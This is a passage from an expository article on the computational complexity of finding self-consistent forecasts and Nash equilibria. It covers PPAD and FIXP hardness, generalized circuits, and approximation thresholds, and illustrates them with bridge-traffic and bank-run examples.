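Daskalakis and colleagues solve this by averaging the circuit's results over many points near the forecast. The cube is divided into tiny cells, and in each cell the circuit shifts the forecast in one of four directions. The game runs the circuit at 68,921 points in a 41 × 41 × 41 grid around the forecast, with spacing far smaller than a cell's width. Along each axis, at most one of the 41 positions can be too close to a threshold, so the circuit is unreliable at no more than 5,043 points, or about 7%.

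The game then averages the shifts and sets each coordinate player's probability equal to its own copy plus the average shift, so the average shift must be almost zero in equilibrium. The shifts can nearly cancel only if all four directions occur among the reliable points. The forecast must therefore lie where cells of all four kinds meet, and such a point solves the original problem.

### From many players to two

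This game has so many players that listing every player's payoff for every combination of choices would take far too long. With 100 players and two strategies each, the list would have about 1.3 × 10^32 entries. But each player's payoff depends on only a few others, so the game can be described briefly. Games described this way are called graphical games.

To get an ordinary payoff table, Daskalakis and colleagues replace all these players with three representatives. They divide the players into three groups so that no two players in a group affect each other or the same third player. Each representative chooses one player from its group and a strategy for that player. A high-stakes side game, similar to rock–paper–scissors, makes the representatives choose each of their players about equally often. This proves that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for three players, whereas their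 first version of the result needed four.

Many researchers expected two-player games to be easier. A three-player game with whole-number payoffs may have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, but a two-player game with such payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. Once we know which strategies each player uses with positive probability, linear programming finds the probabilities efficiently. It also finds an equilibrium of any two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and matching pennies is essentially a game of this kind.

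In other games, it is hard to find out which strategies the players use. If two players have 50 strategies each, there are about 10^30 possible answers, although a table of 5,000 payoffs describes the game completely.

In 2006 Chen and Deng proved that the two-player problem is also PPAD-complete. One obstacle had been that the multiplication gadget requires a product of two players' probabilities. A player's expected payoff against a single opponent is a weighted sum of that opponent's probabilities, so it cannot contain such a product. But the construction needs to multiply only by constants, which is possible with two players.

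Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) give the full proof in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* and show that the problem remains PPAD-complete in several apparently easier forms. One allows a margin of error that shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. Another allows only payoffs of 0 and 1, as in matching pennies.

Small random changes to the payoffs do not make the problem easy either. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find an equilibrium of a game with randomly perturbed payoffs in expected time polynomial in the size of the game and the inverse of the size of the perturbation, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. In linear programming, by contrast, such perturbations make the simplex method run in polynomial time on average. When a game's payoffs are entirely random, however, an algorithm can find an equilibrium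 in polynomial time on average.

The same work shows that market-clearing prices, at which supply equals demand for every good, are PPAD-hard to compute. An economist who wants to announce these prices in advance may therefore face the same obstacle as someone forecasting a game.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that if the existence of equilibria is relevant to economic debates, the difficulty of finding them is equally relevant.

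### Generalized circuits

The two-player proof of Chen and colleagues replaces graphical games with an intermediate problem, the generalized circuit. Its wires may form cycles, so a gate's output may depend on itself, and we can't always evaluate the gates one after another as we would in an ordinary circuit. Instead, the gates are constraints on a set of numbers, and the task is to find values that satisfy all of them at once.

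*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact definition. Each node has a value between 0 and 1 and is the output of exactly one gate, which has at most two inputs. Gates can set a constant, scale by a constant, copy, add, subtract or compare. Each constraint must hold to within a tolerance τ, and the comparison gate has to be right only when its inputs differ by more than τ. The original definition by Chen and colleagues also includes gates for "and", "or" and "not".

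Suppose forecasting x always leads to the outcome 0.9 − x. Three gates can describe this. The first sets a to 0.9, the second sets y to a − x, and the third copies y back to x. If we run the gates in a loop, starting with x = 0.2, we get 0.7, then 0.2, then 0.7 again, and never reach a solution. But x = y = 0.45 satisfies all three constraints. If each gate can be off by up to τ, then x may differ from 0.45 by as much as 1.5τ.

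A cycle like this turns a circuit for any response map into a search for a fixed point of that map. As before, the comparison gate is unreliable near ties, and averaging fixes this.

To turn a generalized circuit with K nodes into a game, Chen and colleagues give each of two players 2K strategies, two for each node. The main payoffs are those of a high-stakes matching game in which the first player tries to choose the same node as the second, and the second tries to choose a different one. In equilibrium, both players must therefore spread their probability almost evenly, with about 1/K on each node. The first player's split of this 1/K between the node's two strategies represents the node's value, and small adjustments to the payoffs enforce the gates. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* describes the result as a game in which every equilibrium simulates the original circuits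 gate by gate.

### A game between a forecaster and the world

If players can choose any point in a continuous range, a much simpler game, called the imitation game, has the same connection to fixed points. Anagnostides and colleagues use it as a standard tool and cite McLennan and Tourky's 2010 work among its sources. It is unrelated to Turing's test of the same name.

In this two-player game, the forecaster chooses a forecast x and the world simultaneously chooses an outcome y. The forecaster's payoff is minus the squared distance between x and y, and the world's payoff is minus the squared distance between y and f(x), where f is the response map. The forecaster therefore does best by setting x equal to y, and the world does best by setting y equal to f(x).

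In equilibrium, x = y = f(x). The forecaster's only best choice is the average of y, even if the world randomises, because the average minimises the expected squared distance. The forecaster therefore chooses a single x. The world's only best choice is then y = f(x), and the forecaster's best choice is x = y. Conversely, any fixed point x with y = x is an equilibrium, because both players get 0, the highest possible payoff. For the bridge, the only equilibrium is for the city to forecast 42.9% and for 42.9% of drivers to come.

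An approximate equilibrium gives an approximately consistent forecast. If the players choose definite values of x and y, and neither could improve their payoff by more than ε, then x is at most √ε from y, and y is at most √ε from f(x). So x is at most 2√ε from f(x). With ε = 0.0001, the forecast misses by at most 0.02.

The imitation game does not by itself show that games with payoff tables are hard. To write it as a table, we would have to restrict x and y to a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the table could check every grid point. Generalized circuits avoid this problem because their games need only a few strategies for each gate.

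The simple form of the game is still useful for studying continuous choices. Anagnostides and colleagues use it to show that correlated equilibria can be PPAD-hard to find, even though they only have to meet weaker conditions than Nash equilibria.

### Choosing among consistent forecasts

Many games have several equilibria, and a forecaster may care which one comes true. Suppose two friends want to meet but cannot talk beforehand. Each gets 2 if they both go to the park, 1 if they both go to the café, and nothing if they miss each other. A public forecast that both will go to the park is self-consistent, and so is one that both will go to the café. In a third self-consistent forecast, each friend goes to the park with probability 1/3, and their expected payoff is only 2/3 each.

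In this example it is easy to list the consistent forecasts and choose the best one. In general, an equilibrium with a particular property may not exist, so NP-completeness is possible again. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives the players at least a given payoff.

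Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later proved hardness for many such properties with a single construction. They turn a logical formula into a two-player game that always has one poor equilibrium, in which both players choose a default strategy. The game has better equilibria exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes it true. Anyone who could quickly find the best self-consistent forecast could therefore quickly solve every problem in NP. But a forecaster who accepts any self-consistent forecast can announce the poor equilibrium immediately.

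A forecaster may instead want to know which equilibrium a particular process will reach. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, for example, finds an equilibrium of a two-player game by following a path from a known starting point. It often works well in practice, but in the worst case the path is exponentially long. In 2011 Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Rahul Savani proved that finding any of the equilibria this algorithm could reach is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is much larger.

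Finding the end of a particular path is harder than END-OF-LINE because END-OF-LINE accepts the end of any path. Suppose, as in the cryptographic constructions, that each node of a graph is a possible state of a reversible computation with limited memory. The path from the initial state ends at the result of the computation, but the graph may have other ends unrelated to that result. Checking that a node is an end is easy, but there is no known quick way to check that it is the end of the path from the initial state.

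John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a method for deciding which equilibrium rational players will choose. It starts with a shared initial expectation of how everyone will act, and gradually replaces it with the players' best responses to one another. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved that finding the equilibrium this method selects is also PSPACE-complete. If players will follow any self-consistent forecast they read, the forecaster can publish whichever equilibrium is easiest to find. But if the players would settle on the equilibrium selected by Harsanyi and Selten's method regardless of the forecast, the forecaster would have to find that one.

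## What counts as an approximately self-consistent forecast

An exact fixed point may be irrational, so a forecaster usually has to settle for an approximation. As the example of Nash's map showed, a forecast with a small gap under one map can still have a large error once people read it. Even with the right response map, "approximately self-consistent" can mean at least four things. The table applies each of them to the city's forecast of 240 hourly traffic shares on its ten bridges, with a tolerance ε of one percentage point.

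| Meaning | Condition | What it allows in the city's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | Every figure is within ε of its outcome | Every figure misses by one point |
| Nearness | Every figure is within ε of its value at some exact fixed point | Misses of up to 1 + L points |
| Small average gap | The gaps of the individual figures average at most ε | Two figures miss by 100 points and the rest are exact |
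| Mostly right | All but a share δ of the figures are within ε of their outcomes | With δ = 5%, twelve figures miss by any amount |

Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, calls finding a point with a small gap the "almost" problem and finding a point close to an exact fixed point the "near" problem. Solving the "almost" problem does not necessarily solve the "near" problem, because a forecast can have a small gap and still be very far from every fixed point.

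### A bank with one consistent forecast

Suppose that a bank borrows overnight from many lenders, and that each lender decides afresh every day whether to withdraw. Every morning an analyst publishes a forecast x of the share who will withdraw that day. Lenders are afraid of being the last to leave, so unless the forecast is very low, a higher one leads more of them to withdraw. The response map is

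f(x) = min(1, x + 0.01 + 2(x − 0.3)²).

If the analyst forecasts 30%, 31% withdraw, so the forecast is off by one point. The squared term is never negative, so the outcome exceeds the forecast by at least one point unless everyone withdraws. The only exactly self-consistent forecast is therefore 100%, far from 30%.

Someone who needs a figure for today can use the forecast of 30% and be wrong by one point. But if the analyst tries to remove the error by publishing each day's outcome as the next day's forecast, the error grows. On the second day the forecast is 31% and 32.0% withdraw, followed by 33.1% on the third day and 34.3% on the fourth. Every forecast in the first six days misses by less than two points, which gives little warning that 42% will withdraw on the eighth day, 86% on the twelfth, and everyone on the thirteenth.

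If the analyst had published 30% every morning, and lenders had kept believing it, 31% would have withdrawn each day. The run happens only because the analyst keeps correcting the forecast.

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, compare this situation to a physical system slightly off balance, where the net force may be tiny even though the nearest equilibrium is far away.

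The analyst could demand a smaller gap. For this bank, the gap is below one point only if the forecast is above 99%, so a strict enough tolerance does lead to the fixed point. But the right tolerance depends on the response map. If the formula used 0.0001 instead of 0.01, a forecast of 30% would miss by only a hundredth of a point, though 100% would still be the only fixed point.

Etessami and Yannakakis use this dependence to reconcile two claims in the older literature. Robert Anderson proved several theorems showing that "almost" implies "near". For any one continuous map and any desired distance, there is a tolerance small enough that every point with a gap below it lies within that distance of an exact fixed point. Herbert Scarf, who devised an early algorithm for finding points with a small gap, remarked that there is no general constructive way to get from such points to an exact fixed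 point. Both were right, because Anderson's tolerance can depend on the map, while Scarf wanted a method that works for every map.

### When a small gap is enough

A small gap does guarantee nearness if the response map is a contraction, meaning that L is below 1. Let x be a forecast with a gap of at most ε, and let x* be the fixed point. The distance from x to x* is at most the distance from x to f(x), plus the distance from f(x) to x*. The first of these distances is at most ε. Since x* = f(x*), the other is at most L times the distance from x to x*. Therefore

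distance from x to x* ≤ ε + L × (distance from x to x*),

and rearranging gives

distance from x to x* ≤ ε/(1 − L).

The following banks all have a one-point gap at a forecast of 30%, but their lenders react to forecasts with different strength.

| Response map | L | ε/(1 − L) | Only consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0.16 + 0.5x | 0.5 | 2 points | 32% |
| f(x) = 0.04 + 0.9x | 0.9 | 10 points | 40% |
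| f(x) = 0.016 + 0.98x | 0.98 | 50 points | 80% |

In each case the consistent forecast is exactly as far away as the formula allows. Re-forecasting daily would converge to it, because repeatedly applying a contraction converges to its fixed point. The guarantee becomes useless as L approaches 1, and it does not apply to the first bank. That bank's curve has a slope of exactly 1 at a forecast of 30%, so near there the outcome stays about one point above the forecast.

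The forecaster can compensate for an L close to 1 by aiming for a smaller gap. A gap of ε(1 − L) guarantees that the forecast is within ε of the fixed point. Even if 1 − L is one millionth, this takes only six more decimal digits of accuracy. Etessami and Yannakakis use this argument to show that finding a point near the fixed point of a contraction belongs to PPAD, provided the map is easy to compute and L is not extremely close to 1.

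A small gap can guarantee nearness even when the map is not a contraction. In the bridge example L is 2.5, but a higher forecast always leads fewer drivers to come, so a forecast above the consistent value produces an outcome below it, and vice versa. The consistent value therefore lies between the forecast and its outcome, and its distance from the forecast is at most the gap. When the forecast is a single number, a small gap can therefore be misleading only if people's reactions reinforce the forecast, as they do in a bank run.

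### Near a fixed point but wrong

A forecast near a fixed point doesn't necessarily have a small gap either. If it is within ε of the fixed point, its gap is at most (1 + L)ε, which can be large if people react sharply. Suppose the drivers in the bridge example are forty times as sensitive to crowding, so that 400 replaces 10 in the formula. The consistent forecast is then about 40.1%. If the city publishes 41.1%, one point higher, about 1.2% of drivers come.

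Small errors in the forecaster's model can also change which forecasts are near a fixed point. Suppose the true constant in the bank's formula is either 0.0001 or −0.0001. No survey of lenders could distinguish these cases, which differ by only 0.02 percentage points. In the first case the only fixed point is 100%. In the second there are two more, at about 29.3% and 30.7%. An analyst who wants to be near a fixed point must know which case holds, but a forecast of 30% misses by 0.01 percentage points in both. In general, if the model's outcomes are within η of the true ones, a forecast's true gap is at most η more than its gap in the model.

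The bank example also shows that getting close to a fixed point can be the wrong goal. To be within a point of one, an analyst has to forecast at least 99%, and everyone withdraws. If a one-point gap between forecast and outcome is acceptable, the analyst can forecast 30%, and the bank loses 31% of its loans for the day.

### What an error costs different readers

How much a gap between forecast and outcome matters depends on how the reader's losses vary with the outcome. For example, a bank's treasurer might keep just enough cash to cover the forecast withdrawals. If the bank has borrowed £1 billion, the forecast is 30% and lenders withdraw 31%, the treasurer is £10 million short. If raising money at short notice costs 1%, the error costs £100,000, and a gap half as large would cost half as much.

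This holds for any reader whose loss changes smoothly with the outcome. Suppose that, for every action, changing the outcome by a small amount changes the loss by at most K times that amount. The reader takes the action that would be best if the forecast were exactly right. Because the outcome is within ε of the forecast, the loss from this action is at most Kε higher than if the forecast had been right, and the loss from any other action is at most Kε lower. Even with hindsight, the reader could therefore have reduced the loss by at most 2Kε.

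Other readers only need to know whether the outcome will reach some threshold. Suppose a supervisor prepares a rescue if at least 40% of lenders are going to withdraw. A forecast within ε of the outcome can mislead the supervisor only if the outcome is within ε of 40%. On the eighth day of the run, the forecast is 39.4% and 42.1% withdraw, so the supervisor is unprepared.

Such mistakes are rarer when the gap is small, but they are just as serious. A bank that needed a rescue and did not get one fails, however close the forecast was. The supervisor can prevent every missed rescue by preparing whenever the forecast is above 40% minus ε, though some of that preparation will be unnecessary. This requires only a reliable upper limit on the gap.

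Both calculations are about the outcome on the day of the forecast, and neither involves a fixed point. A reader whose decision has to last longer wants to know where repeated forecasting will end. For example, someone who lends to the bank for a month because of the 30% forecast may find that everyone else has left by the thirteenth day. Nearness to a fixed point helps this reader if repeated forecasts converge to that point, as they do for a contraction. The forecasts for the bridge, however, move away from their only fixed point unless they start exactly on it.

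### Averages and exceptions

Some readers of a forecast with many components care about the combined total. If a city collects a toll on every bridge, the error in its revenue forecast is at most the sum of the errors for individual bridges and hours. A small average gap is therefore as good for the city's budget as a small gap on every figure. The situation is similar for an investor who holds a little of everything.

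A small average gap does not guarantee a small gap for any particular figure. If the average gap over 240 figures is one point, two of them can still miss by 100 points, and one of those may be the figure for the bridge a driver crosses at eight o'clock every morning. A forecast that is mostly right can also be wrong about that figure. Under either definition, the errors can fall on the busiest bridge at the busiest hour, where most of the forecast's readers are.

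Each condition implies a version of the other. If the average gap is one point, at most 10% of the figures can miss by more than ten points, since otherwise those figures alone would push the average above one point. Conversely, if all but a share δ of the figures are within ε of their outcomes, the average gap is at most ε + δ.

The city can identify the unreliable figures by running its simulation, which shows the gap of every component. But marking them to help the driver might make different figures wrong, because drivers would react to the marks as well as to the figures. The marked forecast would be a new announcement with its own response map.

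*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) defines a similar condition for games with many players, called a weak Nash equilibrium, in which all but a fraction δ of the players are within ε of their best possible payoff. The search may still be hard even with these exceptions. Under the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, solving a generalized circuit remains PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of its gates may fail. OpenAI has announced a proof, although *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis.

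### Why nearness is harder to compute

Anyone who can compute the response map can check whether a forecast's gap is small by computing the outcome and comparing it with the forecast. There is no such simple check for whether a forecast is near an exact fixed point, because the fixed point is unknown. Finding a forecast with a small gap is therefore in TFNP, whose solutions must be easy to check, but nobody has shown that finding a forecast near a fixed point is.

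Irrational numbers are part of the reason, but they are not a problem on their own. The only fixed point of f(x) = 1 − x² between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Its digits never end or repeat, but repeatedly halving the interval gives as many of them as needed. The difficulty arises when a response depends on which of two irrational quantities is larger.

For example, √10 + √11 is about 6.4789 and √5 + √18 is about 6.4787, so it takes four decimal places to see that the first sum is larger. Sums of more square roots can be closer still. The sum-of-square-roots problem asks whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k, for positive integers d₁, …, dₙ and k. It comes up when a computer compares the lengths of routes between points on a map. If a polynomial number of digits were always enough, the problem would be easy, but Etessami and Yannakakis say that whether it is even in NP has been a major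 open question since the 1970s.

Predicting an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is larger than a given number k. Like the PPAD-hardness proof, the proof uses a game whose players do arithmetic, but the arithmetic has to be exact. It constructs a group of players with only one equilibrium, in which one of them chooses a certain strategy with a probability equal to a root of a given polynomial. For the polynomial R²x² − d, that probability is √d/R, where R is an integer large enough to keep all the probabilities in the game below 1. Other players add up the roots. The game can be reduced to three players, and a fourth then bets on whether the sum is larger than k.

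The resulting game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the fourth player bets on the sum with probability 1 if the sum is larger than k and 0 if it is smaller. An efficient test rules out a tie beforehand. A forecast of 50% for this bet is always off by 50 percentage points, and any method that guaranteed a smaller error would solve the sum-of-square-roots problem.

The same technique produces games in which a nearly perfect equilibrium is completely wrong about one player. Squaring 1/2 ten times gives a number t smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁸. Etessami and Yannakakis build a game in which the fourth player's expected payoffs from two strategies are proportional to t and 2t, so in the only equilibrium this player always chooses the second. Suppose a forecast says that the fourth player will choose the first strategy and the others will play as in equilibrium. It is wrong by 100 percentage points about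 the fourth player, but no player could gain as much as 10⁻³⁰⁸ by deviating from it. Each further squaring roughly doubles the number of zeros after the decimal point in t while making the game only slightly larger.

Etessami and Yannakakis show that in two-player games, for any desired distance, a tolerance with polynomially many digits guarantees that an approximate equilibrium is within that distance of an exact one.

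No person would respond to a payoff difference of 10⁻³⁰⁸, so it is often more sensible to judge forecasts of human behaviour by how small the incentive to deviate is than by their distance from an exact equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis agree that approximate equilibria are of interest in their own right, but they point out that in other problems people want to know the exact fixed point, and a small gap has no meaning in itself.

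If each individual in a family line has either no children or two, with equal probability, the chance x that the line dies out satisfies x = 1/2 + x²/2, because the line of an individual with two children dies out only if both children's lines do. The only solution is x = 1, so extinction is certain. An estimate of 0.9 nearly satisfies the equation, since the two sides differ by only 0.005, but it gives the line a 10% chance of surviving forever.

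### The class FIXP

Etessami and Yannakakis defined the complexity class FIXP, which contains the problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a continuous map. A circuit must compute the map from its input and rational constants, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with three or more players is FIXP-complete. If the circuits may multiply only by constants and may not divide by variables, the class becomes PPAD, which contains the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. The extra difficulty therefore comes from products of variables, such as the products of probabilities in the payoffs of a three-player game.

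For an irrational fixed point, a computer can only answer questions such as what its first digits are or whether it is above a given number. A polynomial amount of memory is enough to answer all these questions, but Etessami and Yannakakis knew of no better general upper bound. Nobody had proved that the questions take more than polynomial time, though Yannakakis thought it very doubtful that they are all easy.

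Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, proved FIXP-completeness for three models of automated bidding for advertisements. Liu (2026), in *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, proved it for games with three strategies in which payoffs depend only on how many of the other players choose each one. Liu also showed that getting near an exact equilibrium of these games is as hard as getting near any fixed point in FIXP.

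*Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Liu, Tao and Yan, 2026) proves the same kind of exact hardness for a scheme that uses artificial money to allocate goods such as dormitory rooms by lottery. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a looser goal, in which each participant exceeds the budget by at most about 7.6% and, on a scale from 0 to 1, ends up at most about 0.076 below the best result the budget could buy.

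## How much error makes the search easy

A city that forecasts traffic to the nearest percentage point needs far less accuracy than most of the hardness proofs above assume. A forecast of 50% for every share is always within 50 percentage points of each one, whatever the response map is. The search must therefore become easy at some tolerance between the one those proofs assume and 50 percentage points. That tolerance depends on the number of figures in the forecast, the measure of error and the kind of response map.

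### Tolerances with many digits

Chen and Deng's hardness result for forecasts of two free numbers allows an exponentially small tolerance ε on the largest gap, because ε is written in digits in the input. A hard instance needs exponentially many places where a path could end, and a tiny ε provides them. With ε around 10⁻¹⁵, the two numbers have about 10³⁰ distinguishable pairs of values, roughly the number of nodes in an END-OF-LINE graph on 100-bit strings.

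A coarser tolerance means far fewer forecasts to test. Suppose the city forecasts the traffic on two bridges, L is 2.5, and a gap of one percentage point is acceptable. The city divides the square of possible forecasts into 175 × 175 cells. One cell contains a consistent forecast, and its centre differs from that forecast by at most 1/350 in either figure. The gap at that centre is at most 3.5/350, or one percentage point, so the city can find an acceptable forecast by testing the 30,625 centres.

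For a fixed L and a fixed number of figures, this method's running time grows as a fixed power of 1/ε. The search is therefore easy if ε is inverse-polynomial, meaning it shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/n, where n is the size of the input. But the exponent in the running time is the number of figures, so this method is as impractical for ten bridges as the earlier grid was. At coarse tolerances, the search can be hard only for forecasts with many figures.

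### Tolerances that shrink as the problem grows

A forecast of a game can contain many free numbers. If two players have 50 strategies each, a forecast of their play contains 98, and the number grows with the number of strategies. The error is usually measured as the most that either player could gain by switching strategies, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding a self-consistent forecast for a two-player game remains hard even if the allowed error is inverse-polynomial in the number of strategies.

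Their result rules out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the size n of the game and 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD is solvable in polynomial time. For example, if the problem is hard at ε = 1/n³, an algorithm that takes n²/ε steps would solve it in n⁵ steps, which is polynomial. The theorem still allows a running time such as n^(1/ε), which is polynomial for each fixed ε but grows very quickly as ε shrinks.

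Market prices can be equally hard to forecast at this level of error. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* shows this for the artificial-money lottery for dormitory rooms described above. If every student values each room at 0, 1/2 or 1, finding prices and an allocation is PPAD-complete even when students may overspend, or fall short of the best they could afford, by a small constant divided by the number of students. The middle value can be any fixed fraction between 0 and 1. If each student has only two values, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an exact equilibrium.

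### A fixed error on every figure

A fixed tolerance, such as one percentage point, does not guarantee an easy search as the number of figures in a forecast grows. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) recounts Aviad Rubinstein's proof that solving generalized circuits is PPAD-hard for some sufficiently small constant error on each gate, even though the error does not shrink as the circuit grows. His proof gave no useful value for the constant.

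Explicit constants came from a simpler problem, called Pure-Circuit, which Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos introduced. Each node takes the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ means "neither", and each node is the output of one gate. There are three kinds of gate:

| Gate | Condition |
|---|---|
| NOT | If the input is 0 the output is 1, and if the input is 1 the output is 0 |
| OR | If either input is 1 the output is 1, and if both are 0 the output is 0 |
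| PURIFY | If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs equal it, and if the input is ⊥, at least one output is 0 or 1 |

In all other cases the output can take any value. Allowing ⊥ ensures that a solution exists. For example, three NOT gates in a loop have no solution in 0s and 1s, but marking all three nodes ⊥ satisfies them. Without PURIFY gates, marking every node ⊥ would solve every instance. PURIFY gates rule out that solution, and Deligkas and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete.

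These gates translate into a response map. Let ε be any tolerance below 1/2. The forecast contains one figure for each node, and a figure counts as 0 if it is at most ε, as 1 if it is at least 1 − ε, and as ⊥ otherwise. For a NOT gate, the outcome is 1 when the input figure is at most ε and 0 when it is at least 1 − ε, with a straight line between. For an OR gate, the outcome rises from 0 to 1 as the larger of the two input figures goes from ε to 1 − ε. For a PURIFY gate, one outcome rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from ε to 1/2, and the other does so as the input goes from 1/2 to 1 − ε, so at least one of them is always exactly 0 or 1.

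Any forecast whose largest gap is at most ε now solves the Pure-Circuit instance, because a probability within ε of an outcome of 0 or 1 is read correctly. So finding such a forecast is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1/2. At ε = 1/2, forecasting 50% for everything works, because no gap can then exceed 1/2.

The construction needs a more sensitive response map to show hardness at a larger ε. Its steepest line is in PURIFY, where the slope gives L = 2/(1 − 2ε). This is 2.5 at ε = 0.1, the same as for the bridge, but 10 at ε = 0.4 and 100 at ε = 0.49. So if readers react as sharply as the drivers in the bridge example, a forecast with many linked figures can be hard to find even when every figure may be off by ten points.

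Games with many players show the same pattern. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on graphical games in which each player has two strategies. If every player picks each strategy with probability 1/2, nobody can gain more than 1/2 by deviating, but finding an approximate equilibrium with any fixed error below 1/2 is PPAD-hard.

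### The threshold of one sixth

In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved that the generalized circuit problem is PPAD-complete for every constant error per gate below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant error from 1/6 upwards. Before that, reductions from Pure-Circuit had shown hardness for every error below 1/10, and the problem was known to be easy only for errors of at least 1/2, where setting every node to 1/2 works.

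The hardness proof uses a PURIFY gate built from twelve ordinary gates. Each gate can be off by up to ε, and the errors accumulate. At the tightest point, a comparison gate must distinguish two numbers that differ by at least 1 − 5ε. The gate is reliable only if its inputs differ by more than ε, so the construction requires 1 − 5ε > ε, or ε < 1/6.

The algorithm for ε = 1/6 uses only the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. Every number from 0 to 1 lies within 1/6 of one of them. All nodes start at 1/3, labeled as unresolved, and the algorithm updates the labels as gates provide information about their outputs.

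Suppose a gate subtracts y from x. While both are unresolved, the true difference is 0 and the algorithm lowers the output to 1/6. If a comparison later forces x up to 5/6, the difference becomes 1/2 and the output rises to 1/3. If y then falls to 1/6, the difference becomes 2/3 and the output rises to 1/2. The output is always within 1/6 of the correct value. Although it has gone down and then up, its label has only become more specific, and no label can change more than three times. A comparison gate fixes its output as soon as its inputs determine it, and Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos prove that later updates never require the opposite output. The algorithm therefore stops quickly, with every gate satisfied.

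The algorithm needs a slight change for errors of 1/3 or more, because a solution for one error ε may not be a solution for a larger one. Suppose a NOT gate has an input of 0.18 and an output of 0.5. With ε = 1/6, the input counts as neither 0 nor 1, so any output is acceptable. With ε = 0.2, the input counts as 0, so the output must be at least 0.8.

The threshold of 1/6 is consistent with the hardness up to 1/2 for response maps in general. The maps built from Pure-Circuit perform PURIFY in a single step with an error of ε, whereas a generalized circuit has to build it from several gates that each have that error. The algorithm therefore helps only with forecasts whose figures depend on one another through the simple gates of a generalized circuit.

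### Why two-player games are different

Allowing a fixed amount of error makes it much easier to find an equilibrium in a two-player game. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every such game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes only a few strategies.

Given any exact equilibrium of a game with n strategies per player, we can draw k strategies at random, with repetition, from each player's mix and replace the mix with the proportions in the sample. A strategy's payoff against the opponent's sample is an average of k random draws, so it is probably close to its payoff against the original mix. By a standard bound on such averages, if k is more than 2 ln(4n)/ε², there is a positive probability that all 2n payoffs are within ε/2 of their original values.

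When that happens, the sampled strategies form an ε-approximate equilibrium. Every strategy in a player's sample was a best response to the opponent's original mix, so it now earns at most ε/2 less than the original best payoff. Every other strategy earns at most ε/2 more than that payoff, so no player can gain more than ε by switching.

The algorithm doesn't require the exact equilibrium. It tries every pair of samples of size k and checks whether either player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. There are at most n^(2k) pairs, and k is proportional to log n for a fixed ε, so the running time is quasi-polynomial, n raised to a multiple of log n. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. The constants still make the method impractical. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound requires samples of 1,659 draws, more than the number of strategies.

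Sampling works because each player's payoff is an average over everything the opponent might do, so errors in the probabilities of individual strategies tend to cancel. But in a generalized circuit or a city's traffic forecast, each value has to be nearly right on its own.

If finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game were PPAD-complete for some fixed ε, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Researchers consider this unlikely, so a lower bound needs a more precise assumption than the hardness of PPAD. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, used the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, which is the assumption that solving END-OF-LINE takes time 2ⁿ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where n is the length of the two circuits. Under this assumption, there is a constant ε for which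 finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes time n^(log n), up to lower-order terms in the exponent. The sampling algorithm is therefore close to the best possible for that ε.

The original exponential-time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses contain three variables each. Recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude claim to refute it with slightly faster algorithms. Deng and colleagues point out that the claimed savings are only logarithmic factors in the exponent, which the PPAD version of the hypothesis allows. The claims therefore don't directly contradict the PPAD version.

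### What efficient algorithms achieve in games

A short calculation finds a forecast with an error of at most 1/2 in any two-player game. Let i be any strategy for Row, j Column's best reply to i, and k Row's best reply to j. The forecast is that Column plays j and Row plays i or k with equal probability. Row plays a best reply half the time and can gain at most 1 the other half, so Row's expected gain from deviating is at most 1/2. Column's expected gain is also at most 1/2, because j is a best reply to i, which Row plays half the time.

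Better algorithms have reduced the error to 0.3393, then to 1/3, and in 2026 to about 0.30954, each plus an arbitrarily small constant. For three players, the best guarantee that Deng and colleagues cite is an error of 1/2, also from 2026. Nobody knows at what error between Rubinstein's tiny constant and 0.30954 the two-player problem becomes easy.

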